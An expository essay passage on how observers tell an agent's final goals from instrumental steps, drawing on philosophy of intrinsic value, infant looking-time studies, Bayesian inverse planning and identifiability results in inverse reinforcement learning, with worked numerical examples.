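Many of Allport's examples are everyday stories in which nobody has ruled out a second end. The banker may miss his old shipmates or like people to think of him as a sailor. Allport also discusses a behaviorist explanation in which such longings are responses to cues. On this view, an angler who has always fished on mild, sunny days may feel like fishing whenever the weather is like that. Allport thought this explanation left people's interests too much to chance. An observer could test it by checking whether the angler's enthusiasm changes with the weather.

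### Steps that disappear although the agent wanted them

Someone can stop doing something they wanted to do for its own sake because they have had enough of it. Allport describes a novice driver who is eager to master driving but, once she has, drives only to get somewhere. Suppose a bus line opens the week she passes her test, and she leaves the car at home. Her friends may conclude that she only drove to get to places. They could test this by lending her a motorcycle. If she spends the weekend riding it around with no destination, she probably enjoyed learning to drive too. When a want recurs, as hunger does, observers need only wait to see whether the behavior returns.

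A change of taste is harder to detect. The woman may have loved the park for years and grown tired of it just before the street opened. Closing the street again would not help, because she would go back to walking through the park whether or not she had ever liked it. The town could instead open similar streets for different residents in different months. If each resident stops walking through the park when their street opens, they are unlikely to have all grown tired of it at exactly those times.

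That would still be evidence about the residents in general, not about this woman. It also would not help if the new streets themselves changed people's tastes, perhaps because the shop windows made the park seem dull. Tastes would then change every time a new street opened, and the neighbors would see exactly what they would have seen if people had only ever used the park to get to work.

### Things people want only while they are useful

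The woman's tastes might also have stayed the same. She may have enjoyed the park for its own sake, but only as part of a journey she had to make. This is consistent if, as several philosophers have argued, a person can want something for its own sake without wanting it in all circumstances.

In 1983, Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers had conflated two questions: whether a thing's value comes from itself or from something else, and whether people value it as an end or as a means. She thought people could value mink coats and beautifully enameled frying pans partly for their own sakes, but only "under the condition of their usefulness".

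Someone who wants a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, but nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold. So giving the owner another source of warmth and removing her need for warmth both make the coat unnecessary, but they lead to opposite behavior. Suppose warmth is worth 5 to her, the coat's upkeep costs her 1, and the coat itself is worth 3 as long as she lives somewhere cold enough to need one. If she also has a parka that keeps her warm, the coat is still worth 2 after upkeep, so she keeps it. If she moves somewhere warm, the coat is worth nothing to her and still costs 1, so she gives it up.

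| Setting | Value of keeping the coat, if she wants it partly for itself while coats are useful | Value of keeping the coat, if it is only a means to warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Cold winters | 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Cold winters and a free parka | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| A move to the tropics | −1 | −1 |

If a woman sells her coat before moving to the tropics, her friends can't tell whether she valued it only as a means, because she would sell it in either case. They could find out by offering her a parka while she still lives in the cold, since the parka would provide the warmth without changing anything else. The move also removes the condition on which she valued the coat, so it violates the premise that nothing else she cares about has changed.

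Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, also argued that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of that use. A museum would not trade it for a hundred better pens. People still treasure the pen even though its usefulness lies in the past, whereas the coat's owner stops caring about the coat as soon as coats are no longer useful.

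Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, extend the argument to other relations. People may value a dress for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, or a wilderness because humans have left it untouched. One objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to someone they admire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but this doesn't show that they value it as a means. They add that a wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. The wilderness case resembles the mouse and cheese test, in which experimenters cut off everything an outcome leads to.

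If a collector sells a dress on learning that Diana never owned it, the sale doesn't show that the dress was a means to something else. The collector may have wanted the dress for its own sake because they believed it had been hers.

Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that none of these things can have final value, which is value for its own sake, and that they have sentimental value instead. If the coat is valuable because it is useful, and useful because warmth is valuable, then it is valuable because of something else. But this dispute is about what is worth having, not what people want. A woman who turns down the parka wants more from her coat than warmth, however philosophers classify the coat's value.

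Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also consider whether the real object of value is a state of affairs, such as the existence of Diana's dress. They think the dress's existence matters only because the dress does. They add that valuing a thing may mean protecting or cherishing it, not just preferring that it exist. An observer could tell these attitudes apart if they led to different actions. But someone who wants a coat on the condition that it is useful may act exactly like someone who wants the state of owning a useful coat. If so, changing the setting won't show which description is correct.

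### The climber and the helicopter

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, explain the three parts of his fuller definition. A player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the player accepts them because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would gladly use the machine.

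If a climber turns down a helicopter ride to the summit and sets off on foot, she evidently wants something more than to stand on the summit, but she need not want to climb for its own sake. In an example from *Games and the Good*, a professional golfer plays only for money. He won't carry the ball to the hole by hand, because then he would not be playing golf and could not earn his living from it. The climber may likewise be after fame or a sponsor's money. To test this, her friends could offer her a mountain that nobody will know she climbed, or arrange for the sponsor to pay her whether she climbs or not.

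In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen distinguishes *achievement play*, in which people play in order to win, from *striving play, in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle*. He observes that marathon runners won't take a taxi to the finish line, so they don't care about being at that spot for its own sake. But a runner who cares only about the medal would also refuse the taxi, because taking it wouldn't earn the medal.

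Nguyen's racquetball example separates the two motives better. He and his wife are evenly matched and enjoy their games. Suppose a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he cared mainly about winning, he should accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil the fun.

The refusal would show that he wants the struggle more than the victories, but he may want the struggle as a means to something else. Nguyen took up racquetball for his health as well as for enjoyment. Camp, discussing Nguyen's work, notes that people regularly take up hobbies such as knitting and kickboxing for health or social connection.

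Striving play, in which people try to win because the trying is fun, would mislead an observer who watched only the games themselves. In Bag On Your Head, one of Nguyen's examples, players with paper bags over their heads stumble around trying to pull off one another's bags. The game is fun only if everyone tries to win, so each player behaves just like someone whose final goal is winning. Changing the room or the number of players would not show whether a player's final goal is winning or fun. The observer would have to look at choices people make outside the game, such as which games they play and whether they take lessons.

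Suits also imagined a climber who gives up a climb when an easier way up appears. His fictional Edmund Hillary reaches the top of Everest and meets a man who came up the other side by escalator. Hillary then plans to climb Mount Invincible, but cancels the expedition when he learns that the same man has already gone there by helicopter. He finally climbs Mount Impossible, where no helicopter can land.

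Hillary gave up climbing Mount Invincible when a helicopter could take him to the top, and he did not take the helicopter. Someone who wanted only to be at the top would have taken it. An observer who noted only that he gave up the climb might mistake climbing for just his way of getting to the top. Observers therefore need to record both whether an agent drops the step and whether it accepts the outcome without the step. Hillary values climbing somewhat as Korsgaard's coat owner values her coat, since he wants to climb a mountain only while there is no easier way up. He will climb again if offered such a mountain.

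Changing the environment cannot separate some explanations of behavior. For example, a climber may want to climb Everest, or she may want to have climbed it. Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives people the experience of any activity they like, could give her the feeling of having climbed it. If she refuses to use it, she wants more than the feeling. But she can't have climbed Everest without climbing it, so no change of setting could show which of the two she wants.

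## How do people tell a final goal from a step on the way?

By their first birthday, infants expect an agent to stop taking a detour once nothing blocks the direct path. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes, one in which the small circle made the same jump and one in which it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump.

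The experiment relies on infants losing interest in repeated events and looking longer at events that surprise them. When the barrier disappeared, the infants had seen the jump many times but never the straight path. If they were only responding to what looked new, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They looked longer at the familiar jump instead, apparently because they had taken it to be a way of getting past the barrier.

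Infants might also just enjoy watching jumps. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, a review that includes his own work on these experiments, Csibra (2003) describes a control for this possibility. Another group of infants saw the small circle jump while the barrier stood behind it, blocking nothing. These infants then watched the same two test scenes but did not look longer at the jump.

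Csibra and his colleagues found the same pattern in nine-month-olds. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) lists later replications with people, puppets and geometric shapes, some live and some on video.

The infants relied on an assumption as well as on what they saw. While the barrier stood, a circle that jumped for its own sake would have moved exactly like one that jumped only to reach the other circle. The infants still expected a straight path once the barrier was gone, so they seem to have already treated the jump as an instrumental step. Csibra proposes that infants treat an action's end state as a goal if the action is an efficient way to reach it in that setting. This works for most detours, but it would mislead an infant about Suits's climber, who prefers the harder way up.

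Csibra also gives an everyday example of the counterfactual test. People pull the cork from a bottle to get at the wine, so we don't expect them to do it if the bottle is empty or if everyone's glass is already full.

Infants apply similar reasoning to human hands. In a study by Woodward and Sommerville that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand returned to the same box, which now held a different toy, than when it went to the other box. When the toys had at first been in front of the boxes, so that nobody needed to open a box to get one, the infants formed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch.

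Infants can even do this for a goal they never see the agent reach. Csibra and his colleagues showed 12-month-olds a large ball chasing a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large ball went around them. After the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still went around than if it followed the small one through. Wagner and Carey replicated this result.

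Looking times show that infants can tell two scenes apart, but not how they interpret the unexpected one. An infant who stares at the needless jump may decide that the circle likes jumping, or may be puzzled. Looking time also measures a reaction to a completed event. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that looking times can give different results from predictive gaze, which is where infants look before an action is complete.

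### The same stop from different starting points

In 1958, the psychologist Fritz Heider described *equifinality*, in which an agent reaches the same end by different means as its circumstances change. Suppose the woman from the earlier example walks to work through the park, takes the street when the park floods, and catches a bus when the street floods too. Her neighbors can conclude that she is heading for work, because only her destination stays the same. Gergely and colleagues think infants use this cue as well.

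Observers can apply the same reasoning to a stop along the way. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) includes the example of someone walking home from work. If the walker strays a little from the shortest route now and then, they are probably just going home. If they go several blocks out of their way at the same spot every day, they may be buying groceries there. If they still pass that spot on the way home from the doctor's office, even though it is far off that route, they almost certainly mean to go there.

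An observer who is free to invent stops can explain any path perfectly, however random it is. Baker and colleagues avoid this by using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is how likely a goal is after the observer has seen the agent move. The first term on the right is how likely an agent with that goal is to move this way. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its destination, so it usually, but not always, takes a short route. The last term is how likely the goal was to begin with. A destination with a stop on the way fits a bent path better than a destination alone, but it starts out less likely because it is more complicated.

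Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to plan a stop or not, and that a stop is equally likely to be at any of 100 squares. The odds of a stop at one particular square, compared with no stop, are then 1 to 100. If a path through that square is 5 times as likely when the agent means to stop there as when it plans no stop, each such path the observer sees multiplies the odds by 5. A longer detour is harder to explain as an accident, so it might multiply the odds by 20.

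| Paths seen, each from a new start | Odds of a stop, short detours | Odds of a stop, long detours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 80 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 1,600 |

With these numbers, the observer needs three short detours but only two long ones before a stop is the better explanation.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way, using 23 volunteers from a pool at MIT. The volunteers watched animations of "aliens" crossing a 17-by-8 grid to a small orange triangle. After each animation, they saw two paths that the same alien might take from a different starting point. One went directly to the triangle, and the other went through a particular square on the way. The volunteers rated on a nine-point scale which path was more likely.

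The volunteers then saw the alien travel from another starting point and rated the two paths again. They repeated this until they had seen four examples, and the earlier paths stayed on the screen. They went through this procedure for eight conditions, each with a new alien, and the experimenters told them not to use what they had learned about previous aliens.

Each of the eight conditions combined direct or indirect example paths, a grid with or without a wall rising from its bottom edge, and a possible stop far from or near the triangle.

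| Example paths | Wall | Did the volunteers infer a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes, and the paths went around it | No |
| Indirect | Yes, but it did not explain the detour | Yes, most strongly |
| Direct | No | No, least of all |
| Indirect | No | Yes |

The volunteers' ratings depended on two things. The first was how much longer the path was than the shortest path from the same start. The volunteers were more confident about a stop far from the triangle than a near one, because it required a longer detour. When the wall accounted for the bend in the path, there was no detour, so they inferred no stop.

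The second was the number of starting points from which the alien passed through the same square. When the paths were indirect, the volunteers became more confident with each new example. Direct paths around the wall also shared a square, but direct paths on the open grid did not, which explains why the volunteers were least inclined to infer a stop in that case.

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of several models. They used cross-validation, which checks a model against data not used to fit it. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and predictions rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.96 for the model that allowed for a subgoal. It was −0.03 for a model in which the alien had a single goal, because that model always predicted the direct path. It was 0.54 for a third model, in which the alien could change its goal along the way. That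 model treated every bend as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary turns in the future.

These figures come from 32 average ratings (eight conditions with four examples each), so they describe the volunteers as a group, not individually. The volunteers also knew from the instructions that the aliens were intelligent, so they did not have to work out whether the movements had any purpose.

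The best model also depended on the task. In an earlier experiment, 16 people watched an alien partway through its journey and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. The changing-goal model did best there, at 0.97 against 0.93 for the subgoal model. When the alien walked around a wall with a gap that would have been a shortcut to one of the places, people thought it less likely to be going there. When the wall was solid, the same walk did not count against that place. People therefore learned something from the unused shortcut, just as the woman's neighbors would if she ignored the new street.

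A place that an agent visits from every starting point behaves like a second destination. The subgoal model represents it as somewhere the agent has to go first, but doesn't show why the agent wants to go there. Suppose the woman walks through the park on her way to work from her home, from her sister's house and from the dentist. Her neighbors can be confident that the park is a subgoal, but they can't tell whether she loves the park or is collecting her office key from a friend who works there. She would take the same detours in either case, and watching her set out from more places would only make them surer that the park is a subgoal.

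To find out whether it is the key she wants, they could leave her office unlocked.

### A key that is no longer needed

Gandhi and colleagues' Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of short animations for testing both infants and machines, includes a version of this test. A green barrier surrounds an object. An agent fetches a key and puts it in a lock, which makes the barrier vanish, and then goes to the object. After eight of these scenes, the barrier is either gone or placed where it blocks nothing. An observer who saw fetching the key as an instrumental step should expect the agent to go straight to the object.

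In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed these scenes to 48 infants aged 11 months. The infants looked about equally long whether the agent went to the object or made a pointless trip to the key.

The same study included a version of the 1995 experiment, with an agent that went around obstacles instead of jumping over them. Infants looked longer when it kept to its old detour after the obstacles had moved or gone, so the plain shapes and the view from above were not the problem. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants did not understand what the key did. In earlier studies where infants recognized an instrumental step, the tool was either familiar, such as a cloth pulled to bring a toy closer, or one the infants had first handled themselves. If infants don't know that the key removes the barrier, they have no reason to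 think the agent no longer needs the key once the barrier is gone.

Another result from this study fits less well with the 1995 control. In some scenes, an agent had always taken detours when nothing was in its way. Infants did not look reliably longer when it continued to do so, but their reaction also did not differ reliably from their reaction to the sensible agent. Stojnić and colleagues think the new arrangement of obstacles may have led some infants to expect efficient movement again. If so, infants may not apply everything they have learned about an agent to a setting that looks very different.

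Gandhi and colleagues also tested three neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next action and one that predicted the next video frame. They scored each network by how often it rated the expected scene in a pair as less surprising than the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The last column of the table shows the scores of a planning model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

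| Test | Action network, frames taken separately | Action network, frames in sequence | Video network | Planning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Barrier that blocks nothing | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Trip to the key, with the object blocked or not | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks' high scores in the first row are misleading. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks simply predicted that agents go straight to the object, a prediction that is correct when there is no barrier. In the third test, the agent goes to the key in both scenes, and the observer has to recognize that the trip makes sense only when the barrier blocks the object. The networks had seen 4,000 training examples of an agent using a key, but in those examples the barrier enclosed the agent, not the object.

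*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling) describes a later network that beat the previous best scores on three of the benchmark's five tasks, so the early results do not show a limit on neural networks in general.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planning model works much like Baker and colleagues' models, but it also estimates which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves, and it updates these estimates from one scene to the next. It rates a new scene as implausible if the estimates have to change sharply or if it explains the movements poorly. If an agent that has always taken short routes makes a pointless trip to the key, the scene therefore gets a low rating.

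*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses an example to help explain why planning works better here than copying past behavior. A rat heading for a big cheese collects a small blue cheese on one trip and a small pink cheese on another. Averaging the two paths could give a path that goes straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To predict the rat's path when it wants all three, an observer has to combine its goals first and then plan a new path.

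*AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark checked against human ratings, also found that a planning model performed better than a neural network in unfamiliar situations. But that model needed an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene and built-in knowledge of physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise gave their model the rules of the grid, including what happens when an agent uses a key at a lock. The infants had to work this out from eight short animations, so the model's success does not show that it infers goals better than they do.

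The planning model also assumes that the agent prefers to make fewer moves and wants only to reach the object it has chosen. If an agent had come to enjoy fetching keys, as Allport's banker came to love the sea, the model could represent this only as inefficiency or a change of goal. The benchmark counts an unneeded trip to the key as the implausible scene, but such an agent would naturally make that trip.

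## How few settings can be enough?

An observer who suspects that an agent enjoys fetching keys can watch it again in a different setting. Under ideal conditions, two settings are often enough to settle the question. The observer must know what the agent would do in every state of both settings, including states it seldom visits, as well as both transition laws, how heavily the agent discounts the future, and the rule by which it chooses. The agent must understand each setting and want the same things in both.

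### What no experiment can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, comes from differences between reward functions that don't affect behavior in any environment, so no experiment can detect them. The second, *experimental unidentifiability*, comes from differences that don't affect behavior in the environment the observer chose but would affect it elsewhere, so further experiments can resolve the ambiguity.

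In their model, rewards belong to states, so the park is worth the same to the woman however she got there and wherever she goes next. Two changes to such a reward function never affect the agent's behavior. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units, like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every state gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does. Amin and Singh remove both differences by rescaling the rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 40 both become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

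If two reward functions differ by more than a shift or positive rescaling of their scores, some experiment can provably tell them apart. Suppose both give the best state a score of 1 and the worst state 0, but the first gives a third state 0.4 and the second gives it 0.6. The experimenter lets the agent either stay in the third state for good or accept a gamble with an even chance of ending up in the best or worst state. The gamble is worth 0.5, so an agent with the first reward function accepts it and an agent with the second stays. If two reward functions disagree about which state is best or worst, a direct choice between two states separates them.

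An agent that is indifferent to everything is an exception. Since indifference fits any behavior, no series of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore ask only that a method give the right answer when the agent is not indifferent.

Potential shaping attaches rewards to moves, so it is not among the undetectable changes here. When an observer converts it into rewards for places, as in the park-and-work account, changing the map can expose it.

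### Moving the walls of a maze

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with a maze. Wherever the agent starts, it takes a shortest route to a place x and stays there. Some of these routes pass through another place, y. The agent may want only x, or it may also want y, though less than x, and prefer a route through y whenever that route is as short as any other. Its behavior in this maze is consistent with both explanations.

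The observer then moves the walls to make a second maze, where the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding in itself. For example, the walls might close off x, and the agent might go to y and stay there. In a third maze, the agent goes to y, which is at most 4 steps away, rather than x, which is at least 11 steps away. The observer can now compare how much the agent wants x and y.

An observer who knows the discount factor can quantify the comparison. Suppose the factor is 0.9, x is exactly 11 steps away, y is exactly 4 steps away, and nowhere else in the maze is rewarding. An agent that heads for x gets its rewards 7 steps later, which multiplies their value by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Since the agent chose y, the reward at y must be at least about 48 percent of the reward at x.

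The first maze can provide an upper limit on the value of y relative to x. Suppose x is three steps beyond y, and the agent reaches y and keeps walking. If it had stayed at y, its next reward would have come after one step instead of three. It preferred to wait the two extra steps, so y is worth at most 0.9², or 81 percent, of x. The other maze provides a lower limit, because there the agent settles for y when x is far away.

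### Putting a price on every state

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can build any transition law over a fixed set of d states. This experimenter could let an agent jump from one corner of a maze to the opposite one, which an experimenter who can only move walls could not do. They show that such an experimenter can find the whole reward function, to any precision, in a small number of experiments, and that the agent needs only two actions.

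To find the best state, the experimenter first puts the states into pairs. In each pair, the agent can only stay where it is or move to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it likes at least as much as the other. With d states, one environment can contain d/2 pairs, and the experimenter sees what the agent would do in all of them. The experimenter then pairs the preferred states in a new environment, as in a knockout tournament. With 8 states, this takes three rounds, with four pairs, then two, then one. Finding the worst state takes three more rounds, in which the less preferred states advance.

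The experimenter then scores the remaining states on the scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). To do this, the experimenter makes it impossible to leave the best and worst states. In every other state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble is worth p, so the agent's current state scores at least p if it stays and at most p if it gambles. The discount factor makes no difference, because it affects both options equally.

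Each answer halves the range in which the score can lie. Here is the search for a state whose true score is 0.7:

| Experiment | Chance of the best state | What the agent does | Range left for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | Gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5/8 | Stays | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 11/16 | Stays | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

After four experiments, the range is 1/16 wide. Every state can have its own gamble in the same environment, so the same four experiments narrow the range for all six remaining states at once. The total for 8 states is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 experiments.

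The general formula follows from the same steps. A tournament takes log₂ d rounds, because each round halves the number of candidates. Narrowing the range to a precision of ε takes log₂(1/ε) experiments, because each one halves the range. The total is 2 log₂ d + log₂(1/ε), which is at most 2 log₂(d/ε). Amin and Singh write this as O(log(d/ε)), meaning that the number of experiments grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log(d/ε). With 1,024 states and a precision of 1/1,024, the experimenter needs 30 experiments.

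The experimenter can save more experiments by running the tournaments together. After the first round, the best state is among those the agent preferred and the worst is among the others, so both searches can continue in the same environments. This reduces 10 experiments to 7 and 30 to 20. Both new totals are exactly log₂(d/ε).

The method separates ends from means by removing everything that states normally lead to. In the tournaments, the park leads only to itself or to its partner state. If the woman valued it only as a way to get to work, she now has no more reason to choose it than any other place she doesn't care about. But the method can also remove the conditions under which she values something. Korsgaard's coat owner wants a coat only where coats are useful. If the woman similarly enjoys the park only as part of a journey she has to make, she will appear not to care about it. Amin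 and Singh rule this out by assuming that a state has the same reward in every environment.

They also consider it unrealistic for anyone to have so much control over an agent's surroundings, and then study how to choose from a limited set of mazes.

### Two settings for a noisy agent

If an agent always picks the better of two actions, its choice in each state reveals only which one it prefers, so even an experimenter with unlimited power needs several rounds. The noisy agent that Cao and colleagues study reveals more. Given λ, the number that sets how random the agent is, the odds between its actions show how strongly it prefers one to the other.

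Economists instead explain such behavior by assuming that a person always takes the option that appeals most at that moment, but that passing moods the observer can't see raise or lower each option's appeal. Kang proves that, if the moods follow a particular probability distribution, both descriptions predict exactly the same choice frequencies. The results below therefore apply to either kind of agent.

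Noise also removes one of the two ambiguities that Amin and Singh considered permanent. An observer who knows λ can detect a doubling of every reward, because it would make the agent choose more consistently, but still can't detect an added constant.

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, so the woman may enjoy leaving home by bicycle but not on foot. In a single environment, any value function at all is consistent with the agent's policy, and each one implies its own reward function. But the agent has only one reward function, so its value functions in two environments must both imply the same one. For every state s and action a, this requires

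λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂]

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments, and E₁[v₁] is the average of v₁ over the states that the action may lead to in the first environment. The observer knows the policies, so with n states and k actions this gives n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of the n states in each environment.

If the equations have two different solutions, subtracting one from the other cancels the policies. What remains is a pair of functions, w₁ and w₂, for which

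w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂]

Each side of the equation is a reward change that potential shaping can produce in one of the environments. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) explain that shaping produces all the changes that leave a noisy agent's policy the same in a given environment. The equation therefore describes a reward change that the observer would miss in both environments.

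Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. A constant w₁ or w₂ adds the same amount to every reward, which never affects behavior. They prove that the agent's two policies in such a pair determine its reward function up to an added constant.

Counting the unknowns suggests why two environments can be enough. With n states and two actions, the reward function has 2n unknown values. One environment provides only half the constraints needed to determine them, and a second can provide the other half. But we can't tell from this count whether the second environment adds new constraints or just repeats those from the first.

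### A test for whether two settings differ enough

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is hard to apply directly because it covers every possible pair of functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent calculation. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. Each entry starts at 1 if the column's state is the agent's current state and 0 otherwise, minus the discount factor times the probability of moving to the column's state.

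The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Here it measures how much separate information the equations contain. The rank can't reach 2|S|, where |S| is the number of states, because no observer can detect a constant added to the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1.

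The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. For example, a mouse is in a cage with a left and a right chamber, each containing levers a and b. In the first wiring, lever a leaves the mouse where it is and lever b moves it to the other chamber. The second wiring swaps the levers' effects. The discount factor is 0.9 throughout.

| Chamber and lever | Left, first wiring | Right, first wiring | Left, second wiring | Right, second wiring |
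|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, a | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Right, a | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Left, b | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right, b | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two rows for lever a add up to 0.1 in every column, and so do the two rows for lever b. Any one row therefore follows from the other three, and the rank is at most 3. The rank is exactly 3 because the row for "Left, b" is not a combination of the two rows for lever a. Matching its first two entries, 1 and −0.9, would require 10 times the "Left, a" row minus 9 times the "Right, a" row. That gives 18.1 in the third column, where the table has 0.1. Since 2|S| − 1 is also 3, the two wirings identify the reward.

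If the second wiring is the same as the first, the last two columns are copies of the first two. The combination that failed before now matches the whole row, and a similar combination gives the row for "Right, b". The rank is only 2, so the observer learns nothing from the second wiring.

The extra information concerns why the mouse presses the levers it does. Suppose λ is 1 and, with the first wiring, the mouse presses b 71 percent of the time when it is on the left and a 71 percent of the time when it is on the right. It may value the right-hand chamber at 1 more per step than the left and not care about the levers. Or it may not care where it is but enjoy pressing b on the left and a on the right, perhaps because those two levers are warm. If it values pressing a warm lever at 0.9 more than pressing a cold one, both explanations predict these percentages.

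| Account | Presses b on the left, first wiring | Presses b on the left, second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the right-hand chamber | 71% | 29% |
| Likes the warm levers | 71% | 71% |

Solving the equations produces the right account, so the observer does not need to think of these two in advance. If the mouse changes levers, the solution gives the right-hand chamber a value 1 higher than the left with either wiring. Moving there is worth 0.9 after discounting, which matches the difference in value implied by the odds of 71 to 29. The chamber therefore explains the whole preference, and the lever contributes nothing. If the mouse keeps pressing the same levers, the solution gives both chambers the same value and assigns the 0.9 to the lever.

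In this ideal case, much smaller changes can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 trials, the rank was 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1. They also used a grid of 100 squares on which the agent's moves sometimes failed and sent it to a random neighboring square. Lowering the chance of failure from 40 to 20 percent, without moving anything on the grid, was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

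Two environments can pass the test and still be nearly the same. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the observed policies can then cause large errors in the inferred reward, which matters when the observer has to estimate the policies from limited data.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe two sufficiently different transition laws as enough when the observer knows the policies. They explain that the observer can identify some combinations of rewards from each environment but not others, and can combine what is learned across environments. When two environments are not enough, a third may therefore provide the missing information. Rolland and colleagues give a corresponding test for three environments, which requires a rank of 3|S| − 1.

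### Changing patience instead of the map

Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows the two environments to have the same transition law and different discount factors. The woman's walk to work shows why this can help. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 9 on both the work-only and the park-and-work accounts. If she were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the walk would be worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the work-only account and 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 on the park-and-work account. If staying at home were worth 6 to her, she would stay at home if the work-only account were correct and walk if the park-and-work account were correct.

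The two accounts matched only because of the particular numbers and her level of patience. With a discount factor of 0.5, losing 5 at work one step later counts as a loss of only 2.5, which is less than the 4.5 gained in the park.

Rolland and colleagues work out when two discount factors are enough without any change of map. For a change to the reward to go unnoticed with both, every action in every state would have to satisfy

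w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂]

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ in the next state, on the right side, can't either. If the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied states, this is possible only when γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is the same in every state. The equation then makes w₁ − w₂ constant too, and since the discount factors differ, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant.

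The mouse's cage meets this condition with the first wiring alone. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, a mouse that likes the right-hand chamber presses b on the left only 62 percent of the time, because it cares less about where it will be next. A mouse that likes the warm levers still presses b 71 percent of the time.

Cao and colleagues also show that two discount factors are always enough in one family of control problems. In these problems, the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, apart from random noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the current state and action.

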